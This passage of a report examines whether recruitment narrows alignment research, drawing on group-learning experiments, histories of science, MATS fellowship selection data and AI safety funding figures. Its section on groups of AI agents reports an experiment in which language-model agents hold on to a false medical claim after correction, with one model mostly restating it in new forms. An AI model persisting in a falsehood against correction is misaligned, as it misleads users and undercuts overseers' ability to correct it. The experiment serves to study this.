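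The equation also shows that adding variety does not always make a group more accurate. If a recruiter adds people who guess wildly, the variance rises, but the members' average error may rise by more. The equation also applies only to answers that people can average, such as forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive, and not to incompatible research plans.

### Why the results disagree

Derex and Boyd attribute their disagreement with Mason and Watts to differences between the tasks. On Mason and Watts's map, every spot was reachable from every other in one move, so a group stuck on a low peak could escape with a single lucky guess. In the remedy game, players could not try the best mixtures until they had made earlier discoveries. Some alignment research is more like the remedy game, because a team that has spent years building tools for one approach can't quickly try a rival approach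 at full strength.

How people copy each other also matters. In simulations reported in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts, and slow networks did better when agents copied the most successful agent. Copying the most successful agent spreads a discovery as soon as it is made, so agents in a fast network have little time to develop anything else.

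Group members can also help each other instead of copying each other. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated 16 agents whose different skills let them see some possible next steps but not others. An agent could either copy a better neighbour or ask its neighbours what steps they saw from its own position. When agents only copied, those connected in a line did better than a fully connected group. On hard problems, the best solution in a fully connected group of copiers was worse than the best found by isolated agents. When agents only asked for help, the fully connected group did best, although its weaker members fell behind because they never copied the leaders.

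This benefit requires differences in skill. If all 16 agents had the same skill, an agent's neighbours could only point out steps the agent could already see. Recruits who agree about AI risk but trained in different fields could still help one another in this way, while sceptics who all trained in machine learning might not.

Real people also depart from the rules that modellers give their agents. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2025) paid people to guess an unknown fact from a private clue and their neighbours' earlier guesses. Participants reacted too little to new information, even when they could all see one another's guesses. In a bandit problem, this underreaction could keep people from abandoning an option after unlucky results, much as stubbornness does for Zollman's agents, so real communities may need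 less help to stay varied than his simulations of ideal learners suggest. In another recent experiment, reported in *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans*, people searched for moving resources. Being in a group did not automatically help them, and their success depended on how selectively they followed those who were doing well and how fast conditions changed.

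### Changing who is in the group

All of these experiments vary which group members see each other's work. Recruiting changes who is in the group, so experiments that vary membership are more relevant to the question about alignment research.

In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates. A group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups whose members all favoured the same wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when every member was wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively. They did better still if one member already favoured the best candidate. A single dissenter helped about as much as all three members favouring different candidates.

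If this carries over to alignment, a research team might need only one or two people who doubt its approach, which would be much easier than recruiting a balanced field. But the groups in the experiments had all the information they needed and only had to share it. A team that agrees on a failing approach may be missing evidence that nobody has produced yet.

Like-minded people can also improve one another's judgement. In 2019 Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that people usually answer with a partisan bias. Participants could revise their answers after seeing those of others in their party. Their answers became more accurate, and the gap between the parties narrowed. Evidently, people who share an outlook still make different mistakes about particular facts and can correct them without hearing from the other side. People who all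 accept that AI is dangerous may similarly catch one another's errors about a particular training method.

*Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (University of Michigan, 2018) describes how psychologists used surveys and simulations to compare demographically mixed crowds with uniform ones. Small crowds often predicted more accurately than individuals, but their demographic mix made little difference. Because the result concerns demographics rather than training or belief, it provides little evidence on whether alignment research should recruit sceptics.

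*The Diversity Gap* offers a way to fit such findings together, arguing that cognitive diversity helps most with complex, creative problems that people solve in several stages, especially when they are choosing a problem and generating hypotheses. On that view, a field gets more from unusual recruits when they help decide what to work on than when they join after a project's leaders have fixed the plan. But Hemmatian and colleagues describe performance as rising with diversity only up to a point, then falling as the friction from people's differences outweighs the solutions they add.

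### Groups of AI agents

AI systems do a growing share of research, so the variety of approaches in a field increasingly depends on what groups of AI agents do. These groups are easy to experiment on because a researcher can rerun the same discussion hundreds of times.

An agent can produce varied arguments without changing its mind. Arman (2026) tested this in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* with groups of five agents, all running the same model. Each group discussed a false claim, such as that eating only lemons cures every cancer, as though it were settled. After four turns, the group received an authoritative correction, and Arman measured whether it abandoned the claim.

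Some groups also received demands for dissent, which were instructions for every agent to find a different flaw in the consensus. One version sent these demands when the agents' replies grew unusually similar, and another sent them at random. Agents in other groups had permanent roles, such as contrarian or defender of mainstream opinion. Arman ran 310 discussions for each combination in the table.

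| Type of discussion | gpt-4o-mini gave up the claim | gemini-2.5-flash gave up the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Dissent when replies grew similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Dissent at random times | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Permanent roles | 35.8% | Not tested |

With gpt-4o-mini, temporary dissent improved the groups' results and permanent roles worsened them, as the idea of transient diversity predicts. Carefully timed dissent did better than randomly timed dissent, but the difference was within the range of chance, so the careful timing may have added nothing. The gains came mostly on claims that the groups otherwise stuck to, and results on a few easy claims were slightly worse.

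The same demands achieved nothing with gemini-2.5-flash, although its replies became more varied. Arman used gpt-4o-mini to classify 160 of the replies that followed demands for dissent, even though 75 of them came from that model's own groups. By this classification, 94 percent of Gemini's replies kept the false claim in a new form and 2 percent conceded that it was wrong, compared with 24 and 49 percent for gpt-4o-mini. In the lemon discussion, the Gemini agents disagreed about whether the cure worked through acidity, alkalinity or something else, but they all concluded that lemons cure cancer.

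If five agents reach the same conclusion through five different mechanisms, their effective number of approaches is 5 when counted by mechanism but 1 when counted by conclusion. Similarly, five teams of human alignment researchers might use very different methods but all assume that a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. If that assumption is false, all five could fail together. A count of approaches should therefore also record which assumptions the approaches share.

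The models in Arman's experiment are small and far behind those that laboratories now use for research, and newer ones may respond differently. The classified replies came from only 32 demands for dissent. The Gemini groups also began more firmly committed to the false claims, which may explain part of the difference. Arman never put the two models in one group, so the experiment doesn't show whether mixing models would work better than giving copies of one model different instructions.

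Experiments that sort agents by their values resemble recruitment more closely. Hemmatian and colleagues cite work in which agents that preferred others with similar values formed insular clusters. Groups with more varied values performed better, until extreme differences made them unstable. A laboratory that runs many agents has difficulty getting real variety from systems with the same training. Similarly, the simulated scientists who shared one AI tool drifted towards the same plans.

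### Half an hour and a career

The main advantage of experiments is random assignment. Derex and Boyd's two sets of groups differed only in who saw whose results, so the pattern of contact must have caused any difference beyond chance. Records of real sciences rarely allow a comparison in which only one factor differs.

The players spent about 30 minutes choosing remedies, and nobody joined or left a group, trained a student or turned away an applicant. An experiment of this kind can't test Akerlof and Michaillat's model, in which a worse approach takes over because its supporters choose who enters the field. The players also received an accurate score after every attempt. Researchers get no such score on the hardest questions in alignment, which probably makes copying the apparent leader more dangerous there than in the laboratory.

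A participant who changes approach loses a few seconds and perhaps some prize money, while a researcher may have to give up a grant, a set of skills and several colleagues. This difficulty could keep a like-minded field on a failing approach for much longer than any experiment lasts, but it also keeps specialists working on unfashionable approaches that a participant would have dropped after one bad score. Short experiments can't show which effect is larger.

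The length of a session can determine which kind of group looks better. If Derex and Boyd had stopped after 36 trials, before their separated pairs made contact, the fully connected groups would probably have done better. Someone who expects alignment researchers to have only a year or two left could therefore cite the first half of the experiment to argue for sharing everything, while someone who expects decades could cite the second half to argue for keeping some groups apart.

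## Evidence from the history and records of other sciences

Publication records cover decades of real scientists' work, but almost any pattern in them has several possible explanations. A leading scientist's early death is one of the few events that come close to an experiment, because its timing usually has little to do with how the research is going.

### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. The study defined small subfields around each eminent scientist's recent papers, using an algorithm that groups papers by content and ignores citations and collaborations. It compared 3,076 subfields whose eminent scientist had died with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientist was still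 alive.

After a star scientist's death, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Total output rose by about 5 percent, which could be due to chance. The growth came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, and hardly at all from the star's established rivals. It was also concentrated in papers that later attracted many citations.

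| Citation rank among all papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

(The changes in the three lowest groups could be chance.)

The newcomers accepted the subfield's mainstream questions and worked on them with methods and ideas from elsewhere. Nearly all the growth was in papers that cited nothing from the subfield. This supports the idea that a field can widen its range of approaches by recruiting people trained elsewhere, even if it doesn't recruit sceptics.

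The stars had rarely been in a position to block outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge federal health grants, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. After a star's death, non-collaborators' output in the subfield grew by about 13 percent if the star had been in the more cited half, and by about 4 percent otherwise. In the more cited stars' subfields, growth was about 22 percent where papers were loosely related and 7 percent where they were closely related, though that difference could be due to chance.

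Other explanations are possible. A star's death may free grant money and attention that newcomers would have welcomed whatever their ideas. Papers that draw on neighbouring fields may get more citations simply because more people work in those fields. The largest growth also came where the star's research had been losing momentum, so some of these subfields may have been due for renewal anyway.

The newcomers' total output didn't rise, because they wrote less on other topics, so Azoulay and colleagues don't claim that science as a whole gained. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in the abstract of an earlier version that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". They are more cautious in the published article, and add that gatekeeping may help a new field by letting people build on shared assumptions.

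A star scientist's death may also change what people publish more than whom they work with. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* compares collaborators of stars who died suddenly with collaborators of stars who were still active, and reports no difference in how the two groups' collaboration networks developed.

### Reviewers and their own circle

Reviewers can keep unfamiliar work out even when no one is dominant. For *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018), Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues obtained the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal tells reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid and to ignore novelty and importance. The researchers scored each recommendation from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept) and measured how close the reviewer was to the manuscript's authors,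 counting one step for a co-author, two for a co-author's co-author, and three for anyone further away.

Reviewers gave scores 0.195 points higher for each step closer they were to a manuscript's authors. Some of that gap arose because editors sent different kinds of manuscript to close and distant reviewers. Among reviewers of the same manuscript, the difference was 0.088 points per step, or 0.107 after adjusting for the reviewers' prominence. Co-authors would recommend rejection an estimated 7.1 percent of the time, and the most distant reviewers 20.4 percent.

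Friendship could explain why co-authors were lenient, but reviewers two steps away in the co-authorship network were also more lenient than those further off, although they had little to gain from it. The journal also publishes everything it judges valid, so reviewers weren't competing with authors for space. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that much of the gap comes from disagreement between schools of thought about which methods are sound. Close reviewers may also understand the methods better. Nobody measured the manuscripts' true quality, so the close reviewers may have been too generous or the distant ones too harsh.

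If co-authors count as one camp and the most distant reviewers as the other, these rejection rates correspond to a favouritism of about 0.48 in Akerlof and Michaillat's hiring model. This estimate is probably too high, because co-authors include friends. In the model, the harm from favouritism depends on how well reviewers can judge quality, and these reviewers seldom agreed, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Closeness explained less than 1 percent of the differences between reviews of the same manuscript.

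Favouritism also affects the choice of fellows. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a Swedish competition for postdoctoral fellowships in which reviewers gave applicants from their own institution an extra 0.22 points on a four-point scale.

### When the same people confirm a result

Agreement among studies is weaker evidence if largely the same people produced them using the same methods. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans tested this in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), using published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared 51,292 such claims with the results of a large automated experiment, and counted a claim as replicated if the direction of the effect matched. Of these claims, 55.6 percent replicated, compared with 50.3 percent expected by chance.

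They then took 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and a consistent effect in the automated experiment, and measured how much a few authors dominated the papers on each claim. The odds of replication for claims from the most centralised communities were 0.36 times the odds for claims from the least centralised. If a claim from the least centralised community had an 80 percent chance of replicating, one from the most centralised would have about a 59 percent chance.

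Pairs of papers with authors in common agreed about an effect 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for pairs from separate teams. A claim supported by many papers from one centralised community was little more likely to replicate than a claim supported by a single paper.

The strength of the effects could explain part of this. Many separate teams will notice a strong effect, while a weak one may interest only the group that first reported it. Strong effects would then have more independent support and replicate better, even if centralisation did no harm. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions, but this may not remove the problem completely.

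Devezer and colleagues proved that, in their model, a higher rate of reproducible results does not by itself make a community more likely to find the true theory. Alignment research has a more basic problem, because Navaie's small sample suggests that few of its claims have been independently tested.

### Large fields

Growth alone may not bring variety to a field. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 90 million papers and found that new work is less likely to get noticed as a field grows. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of all citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known papers.

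In *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist with more than fifty years' experience recognises this pattern and puts the growth in papers over that period at about 16-fold in most disciplines. But fields usually grow as they age, and a mature field may have less left to overturn. Researchers also cite famous papers out of habit while working on something different, so concentrated citations don't prove concentrated effort. Alignment research is also far smaller than the fields where the pattern is strongest.

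Evans also co-wrote the studies of reviewers and of drug-gene claims, so three of these four large studies share a researcher and probably some assumptions. By the standard that he and his colleagues applied to biomedical claims, agreement among these three is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among studies by unconnected researchers.

### Peptic ulcers

Historical cases show how an idea was lost and recovered, which citation counts cannot do. From the late nineteenth century, several doctors reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs, and some suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than a thousand patients, found no such bacteria, and suggested that earlier researchers had seen contamination. Most specialists blamed ulcers on stomach acid. They had good evidence, because drugs that reduced acid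 healed ulcers, although the ulcers often returned when treatment stopped.

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in biopsies from inflamed stomachs. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981, and in 1982 they grew the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the laboratory. Marshall drank a culture of it in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. Trials then showed that antibiotics kept most ulcers from coming back. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection, and in 2005 Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize.

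Zollman's interpretation that Palmer's widely shared result led the field into the trap in his model has not held up well. In 2021 the philosophers of science Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis, so Palmer's study cannot have been the main cause. They also doubted that historians could easily find other cases where sharing results too widely did harm. The physician Kimball Atwood had argued in 2004 that the profession's hostility to Warren and Marshall was largely a myth, and that doctors changed their minds about as quickly as the trials justified.

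The case still shows that a field can neglect a correct idea for decades and that people far from its leading groups may revive it. Warren and Marshall didn't need most of their field to be sympathetic, because other laboratories could grow the bacterium and repeat the trials. But such stories are a biased sample, because people forget the many neglected ideas that deserved neglect.

### Better evidence, and evidence that doctors ignored

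In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the Earth moves around the Sun. Akerlof and Michaillat recount that it won few converts for almost a century. Astronomers could make the older Earth-centred system fit awkward observations by adding more circles to the planets' paths. After 1609 Galileo's telescopes revealed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus, which were much harder to explain away, and belief in the new system spread rapidly.

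Even without favouritism, astronomers might still have been slow to accept that the Earth moves. Before the telescope, careful astronomers had reasonable objections, such as that nobody could see the stars shift as the Earth supposedly moved.

Scientists can use a theory's methods without believing the theory. Within eight years of Copernicus's book, the astronomer Erasmus Reinhold had based important tables on its methods, although he didn't believe that the Earth moves. Similarly, a researcher who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe could still do useful work with alignment's methods.

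Better evidence may achieve little if a profession doesn't use it when choosing its members. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published figures suggesting that radical mastectomy, a severely debilitating operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than much smaller operations. Seven years later, it still made up 86 percent of breast cancer surgery. Trainees qualified by showing they could perform it, so Crile's findings had no influence on who became a surgeon. A large randomised trial confirmed his findings in 1981. Some caution had been reasonable, because Crile's patients weren't assigned to operations at random, but leading surgeons also fiercely opposed the trial that could have settled the question.

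If an alignment programme selects people for how well they know the field's arguments, better tests of alignment methods won't change who gets in unless the programme uses those tests to judge applicants' work.

### The amyloid dispute

A harmful consensus is much harder to recognise before anyone knows the answer. Since the early 1990s, the leading theory of Alzheimer's disease has been that a build-up of the protein fragment amyloid-beta in the brain triggers the disease. In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley reported in the medical news outlet STAT that researchers with rival theories had struggled to get grants, publish in leading journals and find jobs. They blamed an influential group of amyloid supporters. By then, drugs aimed at amyloid had repeatedly failed in trials.

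Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis, such as John Hardy and Dennis Selkoe, argue that it attracted the most work because it had the best evidence. The mutations known to cause inherited early-onset Alzheimer's affect how the body produces amyloid-beta. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid-beta comes from, and usually develop amyloid deposits by middle age. A rare genetic variant that reduces amyloid-beta production protects against the disease. On this view, many of the failed trials treated patients too late or removed too little amyloid.

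A 2022 trial tested the drug lecanemab in 1,795 participants. Over 18 months, patients who received it declined 27 percent more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. Some patients had swelling or bleeding in the brain. Supporters of the amyloid theory took the result as confirmation that amyloid matters, while critics questioned whether patients would notice such a small benefit.

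Amyloid may trigger Alzheimer's, and the field may still have put too much effort into studying it, since by Kitcher's arithmetic a field often does better when some researchers work on a less likely approach. The critics' accounts are evidence of favouritism, but they don't show that the rejected proposals were better than the funded ones.

### The need for shared standards

Even people who want more variety in science accept that a field needs some uniformity to work. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that scientists can't judge new research unless they agree on which problems matter, which methods and data are acceptable, and what justifies a claim. Specialists also depend on results they can't check themselves, so they need to trust the people who produced them. That trust grows from shared training and familiar methods.

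This familiarity also makes colleagues' confirmations less independent, so the more closely scientists work together, the less their agreement adds to the evidence for a result, even though they feel surer of it. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn nevertheless thought that fields need this kind of narrowing, because only a detailed common framework lets scientists notice when something doesn't fit.

Duede and Evans illustrate the risk with the history of AI. Early successes with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules and suit tasks such as chess and proving theorems, drew interest and money away from neural networks for decades. But computers were then too slow, and data too scarce, for neural networks to do well, so concentrating on symbolic systems was partly a reasonable response to the machines available and became a mistake only as conditions changed.

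They also distinguish a technology, which only has to work again when someone else builds it, from a scientific claim, which should hold beyond the conditions of the original experiment. Alignment research produces both. If a training method reliably stops one model from giving dangerous instructions, it may not matter that every team tested it in the same way. But a claim that the method will also work on much more capable models needs support from people with different methods and assumptions.

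Researchers in a field can agree on what counts as evidence while taking different approaches. The ulcer researchers disagreed about the cause of the disease but could all accept laboratory cultures and controlled trials as evidence. Alignment research lacks such shared tests, and would probably benefit from more agreement about how to judge results and less about which approach to take.

### How well the records fit a young field

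None of these records covers recruitment by persuasion. The newcomers whom Azoulay and colleagues studied were mostly working scientists who changed topic on their own initiative. Field-builders invite outsiders, which should lower the barrier that a dominant figure creates. But they usually introduce newcomers through the field's own arguments and reading lists, while those in Azoulay's study mostly drew on other literature. Alignment could therefore attract many outsiders and still miss much of what they might have contributed.

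Access to equipment also differs. Azoulay and colleagues warn that where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, the rules for using it will probably favour insiders. Many alignment experiments need a lot of computing power or access to a company's unreleased models. Even if alignment's leading figures left, outsiders might be unable to take up their questions.

Some narrowing may also be normal as a field matures. In *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, Chavalarias and Cointet (2013) reconstructed the development of scientific fields from large collections of publications. They describe a typical life cycle in which a field becomes more cohesive after it emerges, and later renews its ideas by splitting or merging with other fields. If alignment research becomes more uniform over the next few years, its recruiters may not be the cause. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific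 fields* describes the best way to grow a new field as still unclear, so it doesn't show what recruiters should do instead.

The findings about reviewers probably apply best to alignment, because its programmes and funders also rely on people judging other people's work. A university appointment can last for decades, so a biased choice does lasting damage. Fellowships and grants are shorter, so each mistake is easier to reverse, but favouritism can affect more decisions in the same time.

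University posts also protect people whom a field's leaders don't favour. The scientists who entered the stars' subfields had careers elsewhere, so they could wait for an opportunity. Someone turned down by alignment's few large funders may have to leave research altogether. Computer science departments could keep some of these people in research, if they are willing to employ researchers who work on alignment in unfashionable ways.

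## How people are persuaded and selected into alignment research

Alignment research first recruited people largely through writing. Transformer traces the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Many prominent researchers say his essays on existential risk and his Harry Potter fan fiction helped them decide to join. Most academics dismissed the subject until recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Because of that reputation, the field couldn't rely on university departments to supply researchers, so it had to persuade people to join.

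People now enter the field in many other ways. A student may join a reading group, take a course, talk to a career adviser and win a fellowship before applying for a job. An engineer at an AI company may move directly to safety work, and a doctoral student may choose alignment because an adviser works on it. How much a newcomer has to agree with arguments about AI risk depends a lot on the route.

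### Courses, career advice and forums

University clubs, retreats and workshops on existential risk from AI multiplied in 2022 and 2023, and some field-builders worried about how these programmes taught the subject. Many organisers were not experts in AI. They wanted participants to go on to useful work, so they had an incentive to use persuasive arguments without checking whether the arguments were sound. Participants could skim a reading, notice their confusion and still leave believing its conclusion. Someone who accepts the danger on trust will probably also take other people's word for which research would reduce it.

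Career advisers mostly see people who have already decided that they want to help. The applicant guide from MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, lists six organisations that offer free career advice calls, including 80,000 Hours, which has roots in effective altruism. Some of the six specialise in experienced professionals or people from under-represented groups, so the advice reaches a fairly wide range of people. But the guide recommends the same four blogs (including Transformer), three podcasts and two forums to all of them, so they may still acquire the same blind spots.

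One of those forums, LessWrong, is also a place to publish research. Joining its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, requires "significant trust" from existing members, according to Transformer. People can earn that trust by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, but working on alignment professionally is not enough.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that recruitment and research overlap in the AI safety community. In their opening example, a student joins a club out of concern about ethics, reads the forums, takes a job building language models and keeps reading the community's papers in the evenings. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the community's ideas with them. The paper describes one community in detail and deliberately leaves out parallel ones such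 as AI ethics, so it can't show whether AI safety is more inward-looking than other young fields. It also doesn't measure how many approaches the community pursues.

### Who gets into MATS

Fellowships select much more strictly than courses do, and MATS has documented its selection in unusual detail. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that summer's programme as its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS reports that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, so its choices have lasting effects.

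The stated criteria include agreement that the work matters. In its guide, MATS asks for people who are committed to alignment, security or responsible governance, "not just a general career in AI", and who already know the main accounts of how AI could do harm. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) described an ideal applicant who knows as much as someone who has taken an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has done technical or policy research, and strongly wants a career in AI safety. MATS also quotes an earlier version of the list, which included a motivation "particularly to reduce global catastrophic risk" that the newer list leaves out. None of these criteria requires applicants to favour a particular approach. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS (2026) also says it looks for talent that traditional routes might overlook, and welcomes technical researchers who have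 never worked in machine learning.

In an unsigned working analysis from May 2026, MATS (2026) examined the first cohort it had reviewed centrally. Before then, each research team had reviewed its own applicants. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. A language model screened out the weakest, and language models then scored the rest on their skills. About 800 people reached the mentors, who shortlisted 189. Of these, 126 received offers, or 5.7 percent of all applicants.

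MATS's application form asked people to rank the risks from AI. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference order, to check whether applicants were interested in AI safety for the right reasons. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with the mentors' shortlists.

| Applicants, by score | Average score | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
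| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Applicants whose ranking best matched the reference order were four times as likely to be shortlisted as those whose ranking matched it least. This is much more direct evidence for the selection link than a survey of people already in the field, because it compares applicants who were shortlisted with those who weren't.

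The effect on the group as a whole was milder. Based on the table, the average score was about 69 among all applicants and about 77 among shortlisted applicants, and roughly one in eleven of those shortlisted came from the lowest fifth. In the hypothetical pool at the start of this report, a field that recruited only sympathetic people lost over a third of its variety. Selection as loose as MATS's would remove much less, even if beliefs and approaches were just as closely related.

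High scorers may also have advanced for reasons other than agreement. Most of the gap arose before mentors saw the applications, at stages that mainly assessed skills. The formula for the largest track counted research, technical and soft skills, but not opinions about risk. Many high scorers were therefore probably stronger applicants in other ways, or had more experience in the field. Someone can also learn the expected order from a course without believing it. Among applicants who reached the mentors in that track, the score still mattered a little. A randomly chosen shortlisted applicant from this group has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 61 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no connection.

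MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* finds that mentors shortlisted 19.6 percent of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 percent of those who didn't. Part of this difference arises because people who dropped out early often never supplied referees. Most of the people shortlisted, 140 of 189, had no referee at an AI safety organisation.

The scoring formula favours familiar training more openly. According to MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, the formula counts an applicant's research score in full if their experience is directly relevant to the projects they applied for, but multiplies it by 0.85 if the experience is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant. Someone from a distant field therefore needs a research score two thirds higher than an insider's to earn the same credit. The analysis concludes that these multipliers are close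 to the best possible for predicting mentors' choices, but that test can't show whether mentors pass over outsiders who would have done well. Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers who revived subfields after a star scientist's death mostly drew on literature from outside the subfield.

### Whether these signals predict good research

MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looks at 86 fellows from the previous cohort. Mentors gave the 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. Having such a referee did not help predict a fellow's rating once the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores of the applications. The nine fellows with referees in sciences other than AI had the highest average of any group, 7.90, though nine people are too few to conclude much from.

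Mentors' ratings of fellows partly reward agreement. Two of the four criteria are knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", according to MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. Everything measured in the application explained only 8 to 34 percent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. These figures understate how informative applications are because they cover only people who got in, but the analysis still describes fine distinctions among the best applicants as largely guesswork.

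If so, MATS could probably choose some fellows for their unusual training, from among applicants who clear a high standard, without much loss in expected performance. Favouritism is also more dangerous when performance is hard to predict. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model of hiring, a small bias towards one's own school does lasting harm only where evaluators can't judge quality well.

### Who chooses the selectors

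MATS also screens the mentors who choose its fellows. For its winter 2024–25 programme, it asked 12 advisers to rate 87 prospective mentors. The advisers came from safety non-profits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers, and all had experience in the community concerned with existential risk from AI. MATS accepted nearly everyone who averaged 7 out of 10 or more, plus some who averaged between 5 and 7, partly to widen the range of research and offset any biases among its advisers. It calls this a "chain of trust", in which MATS chooses advisers, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects.

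This arrangement lets a small staff support research that it couldn't assess itself. But an approach that none of the 12 advisers rates highly can reach fellows only through MATS's corrections. MATS says it wants opinions from a range of perspectives within the field of existential safety, so an outsider who thinks the whole field has framed the problem wrongly would have no part in the decision.

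Employers rely even more on personal connections. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the strongest point in a candidate's favour was having worked with the employer or with someone whose judgement the employer trusted. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations want people who need little supervision. Such people are hard to identify from credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references don't help much because, in the words of one passage, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

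In the MATS interviews, technical teams said they mostly wanted "iterators", people who can quickly run experiments within an established research agenda. A candidate with a new agenda is less useful to such a team, whatever the candidate believes about AI risk. Most of the technical organisations expected this to change within two years, as AI systems would take over routine experiments and people who can invent new lines of research would become more valuable. MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions, and it has an interest in them, since fellowships supply the kind of reference that employers said they wanted.

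### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. It gets most of its own money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of 11 funders, estimates what each gave to the field in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The table shows the five largest, and none of the other six exceeds $20 million in either year.

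| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the 2025 total. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, it will more than double its giving, but its share will fall to about 56 percent because other funders' giving will grow faster. The effective number of funders, calculated the same way as the effective number of approaches, would rise from about 1.8 to about 2.7.

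The bulletin describes many of these figures as guesses from public information and warns that it may have counted some money twice. Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 includes only public grants. The forecast for 2026 looks high next to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which puts its 2025 giving across all causes at just over $1 billion. If Coefficient Giving gave AI safety only $400 million again while the others met their forecasts, its share would be about a third. The totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which do a lot of alignment research.

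*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the number of grantmakers matters less than their size and how much grantees rely on them. The bulletin lists ten other funders, but no open applications at several of them, including the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic. Most of the ten are too small to support a new institute for long. According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than applications, so people it has never heard of may be at a disadvantage.

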